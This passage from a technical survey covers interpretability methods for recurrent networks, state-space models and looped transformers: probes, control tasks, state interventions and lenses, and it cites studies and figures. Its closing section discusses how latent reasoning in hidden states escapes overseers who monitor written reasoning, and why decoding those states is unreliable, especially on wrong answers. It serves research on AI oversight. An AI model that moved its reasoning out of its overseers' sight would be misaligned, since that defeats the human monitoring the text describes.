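The sentiment studies found a mechanism first and then worked out what it computed. A researcher who already suspects a particular algorithm can start from that instead. The researcher writes down some rival algorithms, calculates the values each would store at every step, trains a probe to predict each set of values from the whole hidden state, and compares how well the probes predict over time.

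### Two ways to work out a nested sum

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema tested a hypothesis on the whole hidden state in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process*. They trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to evaluate bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers between −10 and 10. The networks received one symbol at a time and had to give the answer at the end. The training expressions contained up to seven numbers, and the longest test expressions contained nine, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets.

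One way to solve such a problem is to finish each pair of brackets separately. This recursive strategy has to put the outer subtotal aside at every opening bracket and retrieve it later. The cumulative strategy instead keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number immediately. It has to remember which signs apply, but no earlier subtotals. For the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies hold these values:

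| Symbols so far | Recursive: value in the current brackets | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the cumulative strategy adds the 3 because two minus signs apply to it and cancel. Hupkes and colleagues call the sign that applies to the next number the *mode*.

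The first step was to plot all 15 units of the best GRU for three expressions. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. Unit 1 had a negative readout weight, while unit 12 had hardly any direct effect on the answer. Unit 10 might have marked the scope of a minus sign, and unit 15 seemed to respond to minus signs but also to other things.

These plots could not show which strategy the network used. The recursive strategy also has a plus or minus mode, which differs from the cumulative strategy's mode only inside brackets that follow a minus sign. With 15 units and three expressions, a unit could easily match one of these modes by coincidence. The strategies differ most clearly in the number they store, and none of the units the researchers describe seemed to store this number.

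### How well each strategy fits

Hupkes and colleagues then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the values of each strategy from the hidden state after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Probes also predicted the mode with an accuracy of at least 98% for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

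This is much stronger evidence than the plots. A probe with 15 weights can't memorise thousands of expressions, and both strategies had the same chance to fit. The two strategies give the same values at some steps, including the last, so the correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network partly used the recursive one. The last step also helps the cumulative probe, because training forces the network to have the right answer there. Scoring only the steps before the last number would remove this advantage.

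The cumulative strategy didn't fit perfectly. Its values jump at each number and then stay constant, whereas the probe's predictions changed a little at every symbol. The probe also did very well on left-branching expressions such as ((5 − 2) − 3) but badly on right-branching ones such as (5 − (2 − 3)). The researchers found this puzzling because the cumulative strategy has to recall earlier signs only when a number follows a closing bracket, which never happens in a right-branching expression.

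A third hypothesis, that the network sometimes applies each sign as written and ignores the brackets, would predict this pattern. This strategy always gives the right answer for left-branching expressions, but it turns (5 − (2 − 3)) into 0 instead of 6. The mode probe did too well for this to be the network's whole strategy, but training another probe on the totals it produces would show whether it explains the errors. Comparing two hypotheses can only show which is better, and both may be wrong.

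### Information the network doesn't use

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with bidirectional LSTMs that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe still recovered tense from the final state with 78.4% accuracy on new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the accuracy was 80.4%.

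Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. When the networks learned word vectors from scratch, the two figures fell to 62.9% and 63.9%. In a simpler experiment, the researchers inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, into a random half of the training strings. A probe could detect the letter well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that the network uses the information in a large network than in a small one.

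A separate worry is that the probe may learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. To succeed, the probe has to memorise the label of each word. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model made of bidirectional LSTMs:

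| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also affect comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), so the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

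*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting-based method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Control tasks for a recurrent network should also account for time, because a probe may do well just by detecting how far along the sequence a state is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for this in language models. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For the arithmetic GRU, one could label each expression with the running totals of another that has the same brackets and signs but different numbers. If the probe still fitted well, it would be relying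 on the structure of the expression.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. But it doesn't show that the network uses the property. Tense was present in Ravichander and colleagues' networks, so a control task could not have answered their objection.

### Editing the state

To find out whether the network uses a value, one can change the value in the hidden state and check the output. If a linear probe predicts the running total as $v \cdot h + b$, the smallest edit that raises its prediction by 3 is

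$$h' = h + \frac{3v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This would also test the two strategies against each other. After "(5 − ((2 − 3", raising the cumulative total from 6 to 9 should raise the final answer by 3, whereas raising the recursive value from −1 to 2 should lower the answer by 3, because the outer minus sign still applies. Hupkes and colleagues did not do this experiment in the 2018 paper.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which involved two of the same researchers, ran a similar test on a language model. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, the same size as the English network with the number units. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. A probe on the upper layer's cell state averaged 91% accuracy over all steps on sentences where the network chose the right verb, and 65% on sentences where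 it chose the wrong one.

They also trained a separate probe for each step from the subject to the verb and tested it on all the other steps. The probes for the words in between worked at each other's steps, but the probes for the subject and the verb did not transfer well. The network therefore represents number in at least two ways, which fits the later discovery of separate short-range and long-range units. In sentences where the network made an agreement error, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

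That finding told the researchers where to intervene. They paused the network after the subject and calculated each probe's error $E$, which depends on the difference between its prediction and the correct number. They then changed the hidden and cell states of both layers slightly to reduce that error:

$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

If the probe is a logistic regression with weights $w$ and assigns probability $p$ to the correct number, the intervention moves the hidden state by $0.5(1-p)w$, so the state hardly changes when $p$ is close to 1. The network then processes the rest of the sentence as usual.

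Accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The edit barely affected the predictions for other words. Its effect lasted up to the verb, and it changed later gate values, which the researchers had not edited. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction found by the probe.

The size of the effect is less certain. The test set had 41 natural sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these gains amount to 3 and 18 more correct answers. The paper doesn't report the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction, or of an edit towards the wrong grammatical number, which should lower accuracy. The method also requires the correct number in advance, so it can test the probe but isn't a practical way to correct errors in new text.

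### Swapping a learned direction

As with rankings of units, the direction that best predicts a value may not be the best one for changing it. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, therefore trains the intervention itself. It runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's:

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

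The matrix $Q$ rotates the state into new coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy. Training adjusts $Q$, but not the network's weights, so that the edited network produces the output that the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap. The score is the share of new cases in which the two outputs match.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this method on networks that receive between one and 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses. In an LSTM with 20 units, plots showed that two closely followed the count. Copying both units from one run to another gave the right number of responses in only 39.9% of cases, while copying a single learned direction did so in 82.6%. The comparison favours the direction, because the researchers trained it for this purpose and chose the two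 units by their correlation with the count. But the result for the units confirms that a unit can follow a value closely without being enough to control it.

More flexible interventions succeed more often, so their success is weaker evidence about the algorithm. In one version of the counting task, items and responses used the same symbol, and rotations worked poorly in the GRUs. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear map instead, they could swap either a single count that goes up and then down or two separate counts that both go up, with over 95% success in each case. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other, and high scores for both can't show which algorithm the network uses.

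*Model Alignment Search* (2025) reports successfully swapping a running total within and between GRUs trained on arithmetic. These networks had to output the total after every operation, so any successful one had to compute it, whereas Hupkes and colleagues' task did not require a particular strategy.

### Positions stored as magnitudes

All of these edits assume that each value has its own direction or subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs for which this is false. The networks received up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and had to repeat them in order. Even the smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences without error, so the final hidden state had to contain nearly all the tokens and their order.

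The researchers tested three hypotheses. The network might store each position in its own subspace, store each pair of neighbouring tokens in its own subspace, or use the same directions for every position and mark the position by magnitude. For the first two, they used a variant of DAS that also learned how many dimensions to assign to each position or pair. The table shows how often an edit produced exactly the intended sequence:

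| Units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The third hypothesis came from a plot. In a GRU with 1,024 units, different update gates closed sharply at different positions, which froze different units for different tokens. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new token entered the same units more weakly than the last.

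A made-up example with two tokens, A and B, shows how such a code works. Each token has its own unit. The network adds the first token at a strength of 1, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.16. The sequence ABB therefore puts unit A at 1 and unit B at 0.56. These are the values of unit A for every sequence of three:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
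| Unit A | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Unit B adds no information, because the two units always sum to 1.56. All eight values are different, so the state identifies the sequence exactly. But a linear probe can only apply a cut-off to these values. It classifies the first token correctly in all eight cases, the second in six and the third in five.

The network can still reproduce the whole sequence. It outputs the stronger token, subtracts that token at its known strength, and repeats. For ABB, subtracting A leaves unit B at 0.56, so B comes next. Subtracting 0.4 then leaves 0.16, which gives B again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. It works only if the network receives each output as its next input, since otherwise it can't determine what to subtract.

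Changing the second token from A to B requires moving 0.4 from unit A to unit B, which turns AAB into ABB and leaves the other tokens alone. The edit for the real GRUs followed the same rule, with a learned vector for each token and a strength that depended on the position. When the researchers removed the learned decay from the formula, its success rate fell to 21%. Momeni and colleagues later tested this theory on words, where the full formula did much worse from the fourth phoneme on.

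They also ruled out the possibility that their subspace search fails in small networks. They trained other 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs and so could not peel off layers. The pair edit worked in 95% of cases in these networks.

The success of the magnitude edit alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The edit also worked in 94% of cases in the largest GRUs, which do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the formula can imitate the sharp closing of the gates well enough. The argument for the small networks therefore also depends on the failure of both subspace edits and on the gradual closing of their gates.

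### What this means for methods that look for directions

If a search for directions fails, whether it uses linear probes, DAS, PCA or ablation of directions, the information may still be there in another form. A general nonlinear probe can miss it too. On the GRUs with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%, but a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%. When a network performs a task well and every probe fails, it is better to conclude that the probes have the wrong form.

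It isn't clear how common such codes are. These tokens were random, and an onion representation is suitable only for recalling items in forward or reverse order. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the result as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent *all* features as directions, but they may still represent many features that way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that stored a variable of this kind nonlinearly and used it.

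*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that letting an intervention use any reversible map makes the test meaningless. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that matches the two. The problem also occurs in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person. With a flexible enough map, interventions reached 100% success on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

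Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the nonlinear code in advance. Their formula uses the same token vectors at every position and lets their strengths vary only in a simple way, so it could easily have failed. Running the same edit on an untrained GRU, with a decoder trained to repeat the tokens, would show how much of the code comes from the architecture.

### Four methods compared

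The methods answer different questions, so a good result from one can't replace another:

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit plot | When one unit changes in the displayed text | Whether the pattern holds elsewhere, and whether other units carry the same information | Scores on new labelled text, next to the best unit of an untrained network |
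| Projection | Which states differ along the plotted components (PCA), or which are neighbours (t-SNE and UMAP) | What lies outside the picture, and what moves the state | The share of the readout outside the plane, for PCA |
| Probe | That the state contains a value in a form the probe can extract | Whether the network uses the value, or, if the probe fails, whether the value has another form | Random labels, and probes for rival hypotheses |
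| Intervention | That a specific change to the state alters the output as predicted | Whether a rival algorithm predicts the same change, and whether the edited state is a natural one | Random edits of the same size, and the same search on an untrained network |

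## State-space models and looped transformers

Two kinds of current language model are recurrent. State-space and linear-attention models, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, update a state once per token (a word or part of a word), much as an LSTM does. Looped transformers pass each token through the same layers several times before producing an output. Both have far larger states than the older networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, earlier research on transformers did not address how such recurrent states store and update information.

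### Updating a matrix along the text

In the first version of Mamba, every channel of a layer has its own small state vector:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t a}\odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t\cdot h_t$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the channel's input and output, both single numbers, and $a$ is a vector of negative constants. The layer computes $b_t$, $c_t$ and the gate $\Delta_t$ from the current token. Where an entry of $a$ is −1, a gate of 0.02 keeps 98% of the old value and a gate of 3 keeps 5%. The same gate therefore controls both forgetting and writing, which an LSTM controls with separate forget and input gates, so a channel that writes strongly also forgets quickly.

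The matrix-memory layers of xLSTM store a matrix in each of several parallel parts, called heads. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

$$S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t v_t^\top$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ work as in an LSTM. The layer computes a *key* $k_t$ and a *value* $v_t$ from each token and adds their product to the state. At a later token, the layer uses a *query* $q$ to compute $q^\top S$, which returns the values whose keys resemble the query.

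Gated DeltaNet also removes what the state already holds under a key. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models combine it with ordinary attention, which makes them hybrids. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives its update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_tv_t^\top$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. RWKV-7 follows a similar rule, with a separate decay for each coordinate.

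A two-by-two state shows why its entries are hard to interpret. Suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value (1, 0), and the key (0.8, −0.6) has the value (0, 1). With both gates at 1, replacing the first value with (0, 1) changes the state like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.4\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries change, but a query with the second key still returns (0, 1). On a heatmap, the whole memory would appear to have changed, although only one of its two items had.

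Real states are also much bigger:

| Model | Numbers in one layer's state | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy and colleagues' *War and Peace* LSTM | 512 cells | 512 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | 5,120 channels × 16 | 81,920 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Gated DeltaNet layer | 16 heads × 128 × 128 | 262,144 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 80 heads × 64 × 128 | 655,360 |

Looking at every entry of the Qwen layer once, at ten seconds per plot, would take more than 700 hours. An automatic search would be faster, but searching this many entries would raise the best correlation expected by chance in the earlier example of 100 reviews from 0.37 to about 0.45.

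### Applying the same layers repeatedly

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers turn the text $x$ into an encoding $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then updates a state that starts as random noise, and two final layers, $C$, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

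$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The index $i$ counts iterations, not positions in the text. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state serves to develop a prediction rather than to store the text. Training used a random number of iterations, 32 on average.

Each token has a state of 5,280 numbers. Recording the state only after each complete iteration still produces about 17 million numbers for a 100-token prompt over 32 iterations.

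Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish re-read loops, such as Huginn, which receive the text again at each iteration, from carry loops, such as Ouro, which receive it only once and then update by $h_{i+1} = f(h_i)$.

### States that settle, circle or drift

Geiping and colleagues ran PCA on Huginn's states for all the tokens in a sequence and plotted single tokens' paths in the first six components. Many states settled at a fixed point. Others orbited, such as the state for "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette. A few drifted steadily in one direction, including the state for "wrong" in an unsafe question. The researchers called these sliders.

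They suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some small transformers, and that the model could use sliders to count iterations. When they restarted the model from other random states, the same patterns appeared. This makes it unlikely that the orbits are the kind of PCA artefact that random paths produce, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted how often such paths occur. They ran Huginn for 128 iterations on every token in the test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. About 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 0.14% of tokens failed to settle, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. A version of Llama converted into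 a looped model had almost no such tokens.

These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by hand. A state counted as settled if its cosine similarity to the final state was at least 0.95 in 90% of the iterations examined. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, so a fairly small orbit would count as a fixed point. The plotted orbits are probably still unusual, because orbits were also rare under other thresholds.

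None of these studies moved a state to a different point on its orbit to see whether the answer changed. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a suitable method, which replaces a token's state at one iteration with its state from another iteration. If every point on the orbit led to the same output, the circling would have no role in the answer.

Another kind of loop appears if one plots the state after every layer instead of after every iteration. Blayney and colleagues proved that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer has its own fixed point. In a four-layer block, the state then cycles through the same four points. A plot that joins them shows a closed loop, even though each layer's output is the same in every iteration.

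Whether states settle affects how well a model predicts when it runs for more iterations than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models in which a number, $\rho$, set how much of the old state the linear part of the update kept. After four iterations, this part alone would keep less than 0.5% of the original state at $\rho = 0.25$ and all of it at $\rho = 1$. Training used at most 16 iterations. Beyond that, the model with $\rho = 0.25$ predicted about as well as before, while the model with $\rho = 1$ got worse. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison between existing models, which differ in many other ways.

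### Movement after the decision

A model's state can keep changing after its predicted token is fixed. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when the most likely next token stopped changing in eight looped models. In six of them, this happened at the first iteration for 76–89% of answer tokens. Yet 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came afterwards, and it mostly raised the probability of the token that was already most likely.

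Huginn's state settled for nearly all tokens, by a criterion that required late steps to be less than a quarter as large as early ones. But its most likely token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times on average, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 iterations before this prediction stopped changing for 90% of tokens. A curve of the state that flattens out therefore doesn't show when the prediction stopped changing. One curve for the whole text can also mislead, because later tokens can settle before earlier ones, as *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found in Huginn.

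Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, explains some of this late movement in a much smaller looped model. The model had 30 million parameters and answered questions by combining up to ten of 2,000 invented facts. In the iteration when the right answer first ranked highest, its logit lead over the next-highest token typically grew by 5.8 to 8.0. The state vector kept moving after that, but 96% of the squared movement only changed its length.

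The readout rescales every state to a standard size, so doubling the length of the vector leaves the output practically unchanged. In a PCA plot of the raw states, however, growth in length could look like a meaningful drift. Such growth can't explain the sliders in Huginn, which rescales its state after every iteration. Lam-Muir withdrew an earlier interpretation of the state's speed after finding that the speed depended on the vector's length. Applying the readout's rescaling to the states before plotting them avoids this mistake.

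Results differ on whether difficult questions need more iterations. In Lam-Muir's model, the median number of iterations needed rose from one to four as the number of facts rose from one to ten. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference between the easiest and hardest of five levels of maths problem. Their models wrote out their answers, so even the answer to a hard problem could consist mostly of tokens that are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

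### Decoding the states into words

Researchers can apply a language model's existing readout to its intermediate states to see which words come out, a method called the logit lens. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, compared it with a "coda lens" that first runs the state through Huginn's two final layers.

The two lenses often gave different outputs for the same state. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" for an arithmetic question, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Because the decoded words depend as much on the lens as on the state, they are weak evidence about the state unless the lens is known to suit that layer.

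Lu and colleagues then tested whether Huginn reasons in steps. If a model works out 2 × 3 + 1 by first computing 6 and then 7, the 6 should become likely earlier. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, they used the lens that worked best at each layer. The intermediate and final results both quickly became more likely in the first iterations, without the expected delay between them. Huginn may have done little reasoning without written steps, since its accuracy on GSM8K was then 3.1% with four iterations and 4.9% with 32, compared with 24.9% when it wrote its reasoning out.

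A more elaborate lens did find an intermediate step in Ouro. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used average derivatives to translate each state into the form it would take at the end of a loop, then applied the readout. When the prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens gave words for footwear in the first loop and "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, in the second. Huginn got a similar riddle wrong, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states. This link between the decoded word and the answer is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of prompts.

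Huginn evidently keeps recomputing its answer from the text rather than storing it in the state, even though the lens can find the answer there. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens found "Tokyo" in Huginn's states from the second or third iteration to the last. The researchers replaced the encoding $e$ partway through a run with that of another prompt and left the state unchanged. In all 30 tests, the model gave the new prompt's answer, even when only the last few of the 16 iterations received the new encoding. The old answer faded within about two iterations. Recomputation also fits Olszowiec and colleagues' finding that large amounts of noise in the starting state barely affect re-read loops.

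The same study found that one of its trends was an artifact of how its lenses were fitted. With lenses fitted for only some iterations, concepts seemed to accumulate as the model ran. Adding a lens for every iteration flattened the curve through most of the recurrent block. The apparent growth came from the varying distance between each state and the point its lens had been fitted to.

### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

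Many methods developed for transformers also work on state-space models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three on Mamba and RWKV: steering the output by adding a direction to the activations, decoding intermediate predictions, and recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most worked, and the models' compressed state made some easier to improve.

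*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used interventions to find where the model recalls facts. Middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the subject, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern. Editing a single weight matrix could also insert new facts, as in transformers. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked information flow between tokens in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and found that only some patterns matched those in transformers.

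Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, traced part of the circuit that picks the right name to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to". The model had 370 million parameters and was about 96% accurate on the task. They call the result initial evidence that circuit methods work on Mamba.

These studies don't make the individual entries of the state easier to interpret. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), small models had to remember which value belonged to which key. A heatmap of the state showed no clear pattern. When the researchers translated the same state into a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item, the table closely matched the true pairs. The state had stored the pairs in directions, as in the two-by-two example.

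### A visible gate pattern and several possible circuits

Mamba's gate $\Delta$ is easy to plot, and in many places it rises sharply at the start of a text and at line breaks. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether channels with this pattern matter more than others. They removed the channels whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text in a small Mamba-1 model. The loss on the next eight tokens rose by 3.76 more than when they removed the same number of random channels, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 43.

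In Mamba-2, where all the channels of a head share one gate, the same search selected about 5% of the heads in the largest model. Removing them seriously damaged the model, but so did removing another set, chosen for high activation, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. Someone who tested only one of these sets could have mistaken it for the only circuit.

The plot correctly identified important heads, but the gate changes it showed weren't why those heads mattered. Suppressing the heads' output changed the loss by 1.5 to 7.3, while altering the input-dependent part of $\Delta$ changed it by at most 0.16.

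### Replacing what one token writes

Young's method, WriteSAE, studies whole writes to the state rather than single entries. It uses a sparse autoencoder whose features are matrices of the same form as $k_tv_t^\top$, so one feature can replace one write. Young trained the autoencoder on Gated DeltaNet states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 5,000 passages of text. At each tested position, Young replaced the model's write with the most active feature and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

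The replacement did less damage than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. This sounds better than it is, because the features were far from perfect substitutes:

| Layer | Median change with the feature | With the write deleted | With a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

In layers 1 and 17, the feature still caused more than 70% as much damage as deletion. Random features caused even more damage, so the direction matters, but the feature left out a good part of what the model wrote.

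Young also derived a formula for a feature's effect on a later token's score. It multiplies the intervening forget gates, the feature's match with the later query, and its match with the token's readout weights. For the eight features tested, the median R² was 0.98. When Young used the formula to choose what to write at three positions, and wrote it at three times the normal strength, unlikely tokens appeared in every continuation, up from a third. This strongly tests whether the model can use the chosen direction, though at an unnatural strength.

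The method also worked on a small Mamba-2 model, where replacement beat deletion at 88.1% of positions. On a larger Qwen model it did no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the features closely matched the earlier ones, so a name given to a feature in one run may not apply to any feature in the next.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) improved Mamba's scores by steering it through selected subspaces. A redesigned model did even better, but the researchers changed several parts at once without testing them separately, so the improvement doesn't confirm their explanation of any one part.

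### Reasoning without a text to read

People can monitor many language models by reading the reasoning they write before an answer. A looped model can do some of that reasoning in its hidden state, where there is no text to read. Blayney and colleagues warn that this means losing control over the models' "thoughts", and call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale. Kahn's report that part of OpenAI's Astra is looped suggests that the problem isn't limited to small research models. The problem applies less directly to state-space models, which can still write out their reasoning.

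The same worry applies to models that feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) say that such models remove the main thing overseers can inspect, which is written reasoning. Written reasoning isn't fully reliable, as they acknowledge, because it doesn't always match the computation behind the answer, but it gives people something to check.

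*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) recovered the expected reasoning from these hidden states for up to 65–93% of correct answers in cases where a model needed its hidden steps. On logic problems, the models could almost always reach the same answers without those steps.

Aswal and colleagues show why successful decoding isn't enough. Earlier researchers had found patterns in two such models, Coconut and CODI, that looked like a search through several possible paths and like intermediate results in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the recurrent steps. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its states matched the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's did. They then removed the hidden steps or pause tokens from each model:

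| Model | Graph problems | Without the steps | Arithmetic | Without the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search made no difference to its accuracy on the graph problems, but its hidden steps clearly mattered on arithmetic. Someone monitoring the model by decoding its states in both tasks would need this kind of test to tell which readings described reasoning that the model relied on.

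Decoding may also work least well on wrong answers, where overseers need it most. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* presents a way to find and verify a written version of the hidden reasoning without knowing the right steps in advance. The method succeeded for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. Failure to find a written version can therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what the model did instead.
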